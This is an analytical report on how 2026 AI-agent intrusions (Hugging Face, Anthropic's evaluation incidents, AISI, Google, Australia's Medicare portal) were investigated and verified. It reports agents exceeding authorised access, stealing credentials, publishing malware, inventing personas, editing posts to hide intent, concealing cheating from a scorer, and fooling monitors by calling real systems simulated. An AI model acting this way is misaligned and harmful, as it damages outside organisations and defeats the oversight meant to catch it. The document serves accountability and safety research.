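The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the team that recovering the missing times would take too much time and computing power, so the team estimated them. The transcripts often showed the real time partway through, for example when an agent ran a command that prints the date or received a web reply containing a timestamp. The team used those times as fixed points and spaced the actions between them evenly.

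For example, if an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, this method would put step 105 at 14:02:30. But if step 101 was a download that took nine minutes, step 105 happened after 14:09, and the estimate is almost seven minutes too early.

To measure the error, the team hid known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 hidden times, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Greenblatt acknowledges that these results make the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster together and the test provides little evidence about long stretches without any.

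The team therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Ten were fixed points, which were accurate to within seconds, and ten were estimates, which were accurate to within a few minutes. If one in ten of all the estimates were badly wrong, a sample of only ten would miss the problem 35% of the time. The exact times also came from OpenAI, so the comparison tested the team's method but couldn't show whether OpenAI's timestamps were correct.

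Timing errors of a few minutes hardly affect an account of a week-long incident, but they would make it hard to match the transcripts against another company's logs by time alone.

### What the team could not check

OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the team read dates from 7 July or later. The period excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It also left the team without transcripts from the days before OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By then, agents had administrator access to the cluster running the board. The team thought it unlikely that they had edited or deleted old messages, but could not check.

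The team also could not run the model behind 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told the team that its own researchers could not use it either. This limits what anyone can conclude about motive, because the team could read the agents' reasoning but could not test whether they behaved differently under other circumstances. Anthropic ran such tests for its September assessment of four incidents involving its Claude models, and it withdrew an earlier claim, based on the models' stated reasoning, that they had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. The finding that OpenAI's agents were mostly curious about the scorer also rests on stated reasoning, though from hundreds of agents, whose messages and actions are consistent with the finding.

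OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The private version had more than 100, and the team paraphrased some of the others for publication. At the top of the report, the team says that, in its view, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far too much for three people to read in six days, so the team delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Safety filters interfered with this work at first, as they had for Hugging Face, until OpenAI supplied the model without them. The team did not have time to read all of the resulting analysis, which ran to well over a thousand pages.

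GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. Greenblatt reports that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The model's account did not make clear that the change was malicious. When the team asked a second copy of the model to review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the concern, because the other agents had approved the change. The team saw no sign of deliberate lying but was not confident that they would have noticed it. Another company's open-weight model, running on OpenAI's machines, could have rechecked a sample without the transcripts leaving OpenAI.

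### Nobody independent appears to have compared the raw logs

All the team's raw data came from OpenAI. The team made one check against Hugging Face's evidence, using the public timeline. Hugging Face had reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, and the transcripts matched that date. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was out of scope.

So the comparison of credentials, a hostname and a storage account described in the previous section still comes only from the two companies. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, which could in principle obtain both sets of records, but any comparison the FBI has made is not public.

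Hugging Face's logs would have fixed the blind spot in the completeness test. An investigator could draw 100 of the roughly 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts. The share found would estimate how much of the attack the transcripts cover, whether or not the agents used the message board. The investigator could also take tool calls aimed at Hugging Face from the transcripts and look for them in Hugging Face's logs, which would show what the logs had missed. Both companies would have to share sensitive material with the investigator, but not with each other.

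### Was it independent?

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in the Guardian that the outside investigation was not independent enough. They pointed out that the only people known to have examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", as Common Dreams reports in *'Urgency Is Real'*. They want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents and can compel companies to hand over evidence. The new body would open investigations only on clear triggers, and some confidential information would be protected by law. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and research leaders had also asked the administration for an independent investigation.

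METR's defence is partly about incentives. Greenblatt acknowledges that the team worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The team still stands by its substantive conclusions and praises OpenAI for sharing data while its own inquiry was still running. Platformer adds that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail.

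The admission is honest, but it also proves part of the critics' point. Readers cannot tell which judgement calls would have gone differently if METR had a legal right to the evidence. But the team did publish a conclusion about motive that contradicts OpenAI's account and makes the agents look worse, since hiding cheating from a scorer is arguably more worrying than stealing answers. If OpenAI had controlled the investigation completely, the team probably could not have published that conclusion in the same form. The restrictions on scope seem to have done more damage than the redactions. Nobody outside OpenAI has examined the agents' later attack on its infrastructure under this agreement, and candour about the July week does not make up for that.

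Critics also disagree about what independence requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) proposes a mainly financial test, under which evaluators should neither hold equity in the company nor depend on it. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applies the stricter standard for financial auditors, who would normally be disqualified by close personal relationships with the people they audit. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares office space with some of them. Gyges's more serious objection is that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. So far, METR does not seem to have lost its access to OpenAI because of critical findings. In October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one of Redwood's found new weaknesses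 in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

### Later arrangements

Anthropic's agreement with METR about its own four incidents is more generous than OpenAI's. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended by mutual agreement, and gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. Before METR began its work, Anthropic noticed while collecting transcripts for it that its own search had missed some, which led it to find the fourth incident. As of 23 November, METR's list of publications included no report on the four incidents.

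In October, Anthropic also gave six METR employees ongoing access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require redactions. This arrangement goes further than an exercise earlier in the year, in which one METR employee tested Anthropic's monitoring for three weeks. METR (2026) gave the full report on that exercise to Anthropic, shared a redacted version with only some of its own staff, and published more detailed findings in May.

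The first big test of the redaction terms came in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR had the right to disclose this, and did. The disclosure is valuable because it tells readers how much is missing, but they still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. The report is about the pace of research, but the same problem could easily arise in an incident investigation. An affected party would then have even more trouble than other readers, because it cannot check its logs against a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

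OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Separately, Anthropic reports that it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Scope | Who can redact | Who publishes |
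|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI invited them; no fee, free credits | Seven agreed questions; OpenAI set the dates | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
| METR on Anthropic's incidents | Anthropic agreed terms with METR, whose policy is to take no fee | Four incidents, plus transcripts from other periods | Unclear | METR; nothing by 23 November |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR, whose policy is to take no fee | Continuing risk assessments | Anthropic | METR |
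| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI chose them; METR's policy is to take no fee, the others' terms are unclear | Agreed with each assessor | OpenAI, which can also request delays | Each assessor |
| Auditors under the accord | Each company finds its own; payment unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

In every case, the developer picks the investigator. None of the arrangements is known to let an affected party propose questions, submit its own logs or see the findings about its systems before publication. Anthropic has notified the parties its agents reached, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face about having Hugging Face work as an evaluator. Hugging Face would bring direct experience as an affected party, but it would be evaluating Anthropic, and the agents that broke into its systems were OpenAI's.

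## Anthropic: finding affected parties by searching transcripts

Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in but needed OpenAI's records to learn who. Anthropic's four incidents of 2026 came to light through its own transcripts. Anthropic had to find the relevant ones among a great many others, work out whose systems its agents had entered, and tell the owners. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything.

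All four incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional setting and retrieve a secret. The outside security firm Irregular had built the environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

| Model | Date | What the agent did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
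| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Used a password it found to take over an outside party's machine, and read one person's data | Token budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | April or later | Downloaded user records from a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | In the run studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | Published a malicious software package, then used credentials stolen from a security company that installed it | Session timed out |
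| Internal research model | April or later | Broke into a company's internet-facing application | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

### The July search and the wider one

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began on 23 July, had identified three incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, six of which had caused the three incidents. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that before this it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact.

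To save time, Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts, and the agents missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and the January incident was among them. The July statement that the earliest incidents dated to April was therefore also wrong. The incidents happened only because people were wrong about which environments had internet access, so a search limited to runs that staff believe were connected can repeat the error.

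Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to security, training tasks and the logs of subordinate agents. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

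This search could still have missed an intrusion. The transcript may not have been in the pool, which covered only "many" of the evaluations unrelated to security. The first scan could also miss an agent that ran a script against outside machines and printed only a summary, because the transcript might then contain no public address. The result excludes milder cases by definition, and Anthropic has not published how many it found.

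In the second stage, the AI reviewer could have accepted an agent's account of events, as GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes did for METR and Redwood. Anthropic saw this happen with one of its standard monitors, which flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript because the agent's chain of thought kept describing the internet as simulated. With the chain of thought removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic does not say whether the 9.2 million transcripts included the chain of thought when the AI reviewer read them.

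### Estimating what the search missed

Four incidents is therefore a lower bound, and Anthropic has not published a miss rate for the search. Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that the search misses few others. A search that catches half of all intrusions would still find all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), and the people who designed this search already knew what the four looked like.

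Reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan rejected would not help much either. If ten of them contained intrusions, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.02% chance of including one. Random sampling worked for METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's message board because most of the relevant activity was missing, but it is unlikely to find missing cases when they are very rare.

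Staff could avoid this problem by planting transcripts of known intrusions in the pool and counting how many the search finds. If it caught 180 out of 200, the estimated miss rate would be 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 15%. Counting after each stage would also show where intrusions are missed. If a first scan keeps 95% of intrusions and a reviewer recognises 80% of those, the search finds only 76% overall.

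Anthropic already has about 123 suitable transcripts from a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The seeds would need to vary, though, because a search built around the known incidents will do best on similar cases.

Reports from affected parties offer another way to estimate what share of intrusions the search catches. If outsiders independently reported ten intrusions and the search had already found eight of them, it would seem to catch about 80%. That figure is probably too high, because noisy intrusions are easier for both sides to notice. This comparison wasn't possible in July because none of the three organisations had contacted Anthropic. Two of them hadn't noticed the intrusions, so the lack of reports from other organisations is weak evidence that those organisations were unaffected.

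### What the affected organisations and PyPI saw

Anthropic had not reached the third organisation when it published in July. By September it had notified all the affected parties, but it is not public whether the third or fourth had noticed anything. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) attributes the point about the first two to Anthropic's own post. No affected organisation appears to have identified itself or published logs, so none has publicly confirmed Anthropic's account.

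Because of the secrecy, people asked whether the victim was StepSecurity, which scans software packages for malware and fitted the description of the security company. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, reports that the company had to ask Anthropic, which confirmed in writing that StepSecurity was not the victim.

The affected organisations could settle several details. In July, Anthropic wrote that the Opus 4.7 runs had extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data. In September it added that the agent had deleted a user account. The affected company's database or backups should show whether the deletion worked. The agent also found accounts with names like "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left there. Login records might show whose they were.

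Those records may not have survived. The organisation affected in January learned of the intrusion at least six months later. For an incident in April, the delay until 27 July was 88 to 117 days, so a company that keeps logs for 90 days could have lost most or all of the evidence before anyone told it to look.

PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes, used automated security systems that removed the malicious package within an hour, but it evidently didn't know that an AI agent had uploaded it. Anthropic later gave PyPI the relevant indicators of compromise. Anthropic has not published the date of the upload, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) points out. Mike Fiedler, who writes about security on PyPI's blog, lists no post about the package. He does describe a new check that rejects disposable email addresses, the kind Claude used to register, but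 he doesn't connect the check to this incident.

Outsiders have tried to identify the package. The security company Corgea proposed one called anthropickit, and called the match highly plausible but unconfirmed. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, dates that package's campaign to June 2026 and describes code that steals keys and credentials during installation. Many malicious packages do that, so the resemblance is weak evidence of a match. A file hash from Anthropic would settle the question.

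Anthropic also had to correct two of its own figures on 10 September. It changed the reported time the package was available from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the research model had entered from several to one. PyPI's upload and removal times could confirm the first correction, but confirming the second would require logs from the neighbouring systems.

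The count of 15 systems that ran the package is also hard to check. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors examining new packages. If Anthropic counted the machines that connected to Claude's collection point, it missed any that installed the package but blocked the outgoing connection.

### From operational failure to recklessness

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It argued that the models had been told they were offline and so believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. By 31 August, it had identified two problems with the models themselves, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, but had not decided how much the models knew. In September, Anthropic withdrew its claim about what the models had believed and concluded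 that they had shown biased reasoning and recklessness.

Much of the evidence for the change came from resampling. Researchers cut off a transcript at a chosen point, edit what the model has just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. An AI grader counts how often the model takes the harmful step. If the model attacks only because it thinks the target is simulated, evidence that the target is real should make it attack less often.

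When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, stronger evidence of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at around 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs.

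The three models studied in depth differed. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. Adding a domain record for an established business made almost no difference, as Opus 4.7 engaged the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before. A banner forbidding access cut the figure to 23%. The internal research model had stopped on its own in July, which gave Anthropic some optimism. When researchers reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100. If it kept repeating the same reasoning, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

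These results are good evidence of recklessness, since Mythos 5 went ahead even when it acknowledged that the target might be real. They are weaker evidence that its stated belief was insincere, because a model that thinks the target is probably fake and doesn't care about the remaining risk would behave much like one that knows it is real and pretends otherwise. The reruns also begin partway through a transcript containing many of the model's earlier decisions, which may make it more likely to continue. A reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

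The affected parties' telemetry cannot show what a model believed or why it stopped. PyPI's records could confirm that somebody registered an account and uploaded a file at a certain minute, but the entries would be the same if Claude thought PyPI was a replica, if it suspected otherwise and didn't care, or if a human criminal had uploaded the file. One model stopped because it recognised that a company was real and another because it ran out of time, but in both cases the company's log would show only that the requests ended.

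### What one released transcript allows

Anthropic has published a transcript of the Mythos 5 run, which it finds the most concerning. Outsiders can use it to check the quotations in context, see whether the evidence that the internet was real was as strong as Anthropic claims, and test their own monitors. They can also use another company's model to repeat one of the simpler experiments, in which Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result in isolation. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model clearly did so in its original chain of thought only about 1% of the time.

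The resampling is harder to repeat because it requires access to Mythos 5, and the interpretability work (which examines a model's internal activity) requires its weights. The transcript doesn't show how well the search worked, and it covers only one of the seven runs. Anthropic withheld the other six to protect the affected organisations. The withheld runs include those by Opus 4.7, which Anthropic described in July as having the most serious impact.

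### Incidents at the UK AI Security Institute and Google

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found its incident through its own telemetry. Its *Incident Report* describes an alert on 28 July about data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They searched the transcripts of 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI notes that the prompt named several systems as out of scope but did not explain how agents could use the open internet.

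In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project on GitHub and invented people to argue for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code, so an affected party had noticed a problem on its own. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service, which is more outside confirmation than any of Anthropic's four incidents has publicly received. GitHub and AISI then removed what the agent had left behind, which protects users but leaves outsiders with less to compare. The agent had also edited its earlier posts to look harmless, so GitHub's internal records are probably the best evidence of what it first wrote.

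Google's case is much closer to Anthropic's. In May, its Gemini models entered three companies' systems during tests run by Irregular, guessing a password in one run and using exposed credentials in two others. Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) and Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said it had "ensured the three entities were made aware", but Xinhua doesn't say when they were told or how the intrusions were discovered. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information, a claim that could be checked against the companies' logs.

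Irregular explained that a fictional company's name had overlapped with a real internet domain, as also happened in the Opus 4.7 incident. If both developers used the same exercise, one real company could have traces of both Claude and Gemini in its logs. Nobody has said publicly whether that happened.

Google also said that Gemini stopped once it determined that the systems were real, and that the company did not consider the behaviour misalignment. In July, Anthropic drew a similar conclusion because a model had stopped, but revised that conclusion after rerunning the transcript.

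## The Australian Medicare portal: a disputed account with unpublished logs

The companies that Claude and Gemini broke into have stayed anonymous, so their accounts are missing. In Australia, the affected party is a government agency, Services Australia, and the prime minister has publicly described the intrusion. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of the agency's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where anyone can produce tables on the use and cost of care under Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When Martin (2026) examined the case on 25 September in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, neither the government nor OpenAI had released the agent's activity logs.

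Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises OpenAI's account, in which the agent had to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) adds that the agent was an internal model in training, without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products.

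### The dates in two time zones

Much of the timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the main events in Australian Eastern Standard Time, which is ten hours ahead of UTC.

| Event | Australian Eastern time | UTC |
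|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June, about 4–5 am | 18 June, about 18:00–19:00 |
| OpenAI's security team has an internal record of it | By 12 August | By 12 August |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September, 2:42 am | 9 September, 16:42 |
| Staff find the email | 11 September, 2:12 pm | 11 September, 04:12 |
| Staff confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 14 or 15 September |
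| Services Australia first contacts OpenAI | 22 September | 21 or 22 September |
| News of the breach is public | 24 September, by 7:14 am | 23 September, by 21:14 |
| OpenAI apologises | 29 September | 28 or 29 September |

The date of the agency's first contact with OpenAI comes from Bot Mutiny. The time of public disclosure is when SBS News published *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York.

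Reports that date the breach to 18 June therefore agree with those that date it to 19 June. But Bot Mutiny and Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) both count 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email, because they use the UTC date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. Using either time zone for both dates gives 83 days. The extra day hardly matters when judging OpenAI's delay, but the same mistake could cause an analyst to miss the breach in the portal's logs. The agent arrived at least four hours after 18 June ended in Australia, so a search limited to that date in Australian time would not find it.

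### What Services Australia noticed

The agency apparently noticed nothing until OpenAI wrote to it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" otherwise, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon is not the best witness to what the agency could see, but the agency's behaviour in September is consistent with his account. Its staff treated the email as a tip about a potential vulnerability and began by testing whether the weakness existed. They would probably have started elsewhere if they had already had an alert from June.

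The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff check once a day. It sat there for 35 and a half hours, so staff probably either missed it on 10 September or did not check the inbox that day.

By 15 September, the agency had confirmed the vulnerability with help from penetration testers, who attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Their test showed that the weakness existed in September, but establishing that an agent used it in June would require records from June, and it is unclear whether the agency's logs from that month survived. If the portal kept request logs for 90 days, it would have deleted the relevant entries around 17 September. Staff who opened the email on the 11th would have had about six days to save them, and the entries would have been gone by the time the agency contacted OpenAI on the 22nd. If the portal kept logs for 60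 days, the entries would still have existed on 12 August, when OpenAI had the incident on record, but would have been deleted about three weeks before the email.

Repairs can also destroy evidence. On 14 September, staff were already working on fixes and extra protections while still checking the tip. If nobody copied the server's disk first, that work may have overwritten traces of what the agent did. Novaknown reported on 24 September that the files the agent was said to have written were under forensic investigation. Investigators therefore had something to examine, but it may have been the disk rather than the June logs.

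OpenAI found the incident the way Anthropic found its own, by reviewing old transcripts. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to give the government a full account. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

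### Comparing the accounts

| Account | Blocks bypassed | Commands run | Files written | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's email, 10 September | None mentioned; the model needed no account or password | The model made the server carry out instructions | A small test file, which the model read back | "No evidence" of access |
| Albanese, 23–24 September | The agent got around blocks that had repeatedly refused it | Technique not described | Files on an internal server | Not reported |
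| OpenAI's first public statement, 24 September | Not reported | Unspecified actions that OpenAI "did not intend" | Not reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI's public account, 28 September | The model had trouble finding the figures, then acted without authorisation | The model ran commands | The model wrote files | The model retrieved some |
| Information Age's timeline from the tabled documents | Failed attempts at another agency came first | The agency confirmed a vulnerability | Quotes the email | Quotes the email |

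OpenAI and the Australian government disagreed much less than they seemed to for several days about whether the agent had written anything. Novaknown observed that OpenAI's published statement, which mentioned only aggregate statistics and internal file names, did not corroborate Albanese's claim about written files. But two weeks earlier, OpenAI had told Services Australia about a test file in an email that ministers released only later. Albanese's claim may have come from that email, in which case it doesn't count as separate evidence from the government's own systems.

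Some of the disagreement remains. Albanese also said that the agent had written data to a government database. This would be more serious than the nuisance of a stray file on a server, because a changed entry in a statistics database could mislead everyone who uses the figures. OpenAI's accounts mention files but no database, and Albanese may have been speaking imprecisely.

The blocks may have been at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a separate agency that publishes health statistics, rather than on the Medicare portal. The agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before turning to the portal. Albanese's remark that the agent "didn't accept no for an answer" would fairly describe that sequence even if the portal never refused a request. But Martin reports Albanese's claim as being about the portal itself, and both sites may have refused some requests.

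The institute heard from OpenAI only on 24 September, two weeks after Services Australia did. OpenAI thought the activity at the institute fell below its threshold for disclosure because the agents seemed to have retrieved only public statistics. But the failed attempts probably left a run of refusals in the institute's logs just before the Medicare access. Those entries could help date the agent's movements from a source that OpenAI doesn't control.

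OpenAI's September account covered four Australian agencies, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department. By October, Information Age had counted at least five government websites. The counts could differ because another site was discovered later or because one agency had two sites.

### OpenAI's two statements about credentials

OpenAI's two statements about credentials conflict. On 10 September, it told the agency that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Its public account 18 days later, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggested that this might explain the government's alarm.

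The later statement is probably correct. OpenAI had had more time to read the transcripts, and it had little reason to exaggerate a breach it was apologising for. The email covered only what OpenAI had found by then, so both statements could have been honest when OpenAI made them.

It is unclear what changed in between. OpenAI may have found more transcripts, or it may already have had the credentials in September and not recognised them. The email acknowledged that the model had read parts of the server's settings, and settings files often contain passwords that one program uses to log in to another. A reviewer looking for patients' or users' logins could easily miss such a password.

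The error could have had practical consequences, because the usual response to stolen credentials is to replace them, and the email gave the agency a reason to think it didn't need to. The public doesn't know what the credentials gave access to, whether the agent tried them, or when the agency replaced them. OpenAI's transcripts presumably also contain copies of the credentials.

Both sides say they have no evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal medical records, although Albanese added "at this stage". It is plausible that a site built to publish totals would not expose such records, but whether the agent reached any depends partly on what else the credentials gave access to.

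### What the archived code explains

Martin's article for the security news site The Record offered a more innocent explanation, which began with a social media post. The post argued that the agent had simply found an open guest endpoint, an address that accepts requests without a login. The Record checked this claim against copies of the portal's code in the Internet Archive.

The portal had needed no login for over a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also turned on guest access, which signed every visitor in automatically. A script on the site routed queries for the statistics project on the live server to the guest endpoint, and all other queries to a different address. An ordinary visitor looking up Medicare figures would therefore have used the guest endpoint without knowing it existed, and an agent that followed the site's code would have used it too.

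The archive also suggested harmless explanations for two of Albanese's claims. The same script exposed the server's internal folder structure and possibly the file names that Albanese mentioned, so an agent could have learned those names by reading a public page. And since at least 2018, the portal had saved a dated image in a temporary folder whenever someone asked for a chart, so asking for a chart could count as writing a file to the server.

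Part of this is well supported, because OpenAI's email, based on the company's own transcripts, also describes access without an account or password. The Record relied instead on code archived on 4 April 2025, more than 14 months before the breach, so someone could have changed the configuration in the meantime. But the email makes it likely that guest access was still on.

The archived code does not explain what the agent did next. The address in the script suggests that the portal ran on SAS, a statistics package whose web interface can run report programs stored on the server. A guest who asks for spending on a skin cream makes the server run one of those programs, as its owner intended. OpenAI's email describes a model that made the server carry out instructions, obtained a list of files, read parts of program files and settings, and created a test file to read back. The chart explanation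 fits the test file badly, because a chart image is a by-product of a normal request, while creating a file and reading it back tests how much control one has over the machine.

OpenAI is unlikely to have been describing ordinary guest queries in alarming language, because the later account adds commands and credentials. OpenAI also had good reason to accept The Record's explanation, which would largely have cleared its agent. But it declined to add anything when The Record asked, and three days later it published an apology saying that its models had accessed government sites "in ways they were not authorised to".

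### What was possible, what the agent did and who allowed it

Together, the archived code and the agency's September test suggest that the portal was open to guests in 2025 and had an exploitable weakness in September 2026. The weakness was therefore probably there in June as well, but neither the code nor the test is evidence that anyone used it.

The public has only OpenAI's descriptions of its transcripts to show what the agent did, and those descriptions give little detail. An outsider cannot tell whether "ran commands" means one command that listed a folder or several hundred that explored the whole server.

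OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't authorise the actions, but access to the government's server required Services Australia's permission, not OpenAI's. The agency had opened the guest endpoint so that people could look up statistics, which is hard to read as permission to inspect program files or retrieve credentials. Kwon told the hearing that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", which is relevant to how well the agency had protected the portal but not to whether the access was authorised.

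In a harder case, in Victoria, OpenAI's agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and settings for a reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear whether that material should have been accessible. The key may have been exposed by mistake or deliberately, to let software read public data, and only the department can say which.

The portal's openness may also matter in court. One offence in Australia's Criminal Code covers only data protected by an access control system, and it requires the person to know the access is unauthorised. A guest endpoint that lets everyone in would help a defendant argue that the statistics were unprotected, though the argument is much weaker for credentials and program files. Prosecutors would also struggle to find anyone at OpenAI who knew about the access at the time. The government has been considering whether the breach was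 illegal. Before OpenAI gave its fuller account, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin that it was "still unclear" whether the breach was a hack in the normal sense.

### The government's Rapid Review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the government's handling of the incident. On 10 November, the government published the review's 18 recommendations without the findings or the full report (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). The report, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, therefore came out later, and early commentary on the recommendations could not draw on it.

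PM&C found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but its cooperation since then constructive. Albanese had said much the same about the cooperation in September. PM&C also criticised the government's incident procedures, concluding that they work well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise something like this. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond one agency's website. This fits the tabled documents, which show that it took nine days after OpenAI's email for the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute to all hear about the incident.

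The review's executive summary offers less evidence. It treats the immediate damage as less important than what the incident revealed about the country's preparedness, and it makes no findings on the commands, the files or the credentials. Services Australia also helped run the review, which was sensible for a study of the government's own procedures but means the review is not a third-party investigation of the breach.

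PM&C wants closer cooperation with AI companies, including staff exchanges and technical placements, alongside requirements to share information promptly. The government accepted all the recommendations, though EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no new reporting duty. PM&C reasons that developers can see their models' behaviour better than anyone else can. Developers do have the best view of the transcripts, but OpenAI could not see whether its agent had set off an alert in Canberra or whether the stolen credentials still worked. Faster notices will also contain more mistakes like the one about credentials, which an agency with good logs of its own is more likely to catch.

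### Records that would settle the disputes

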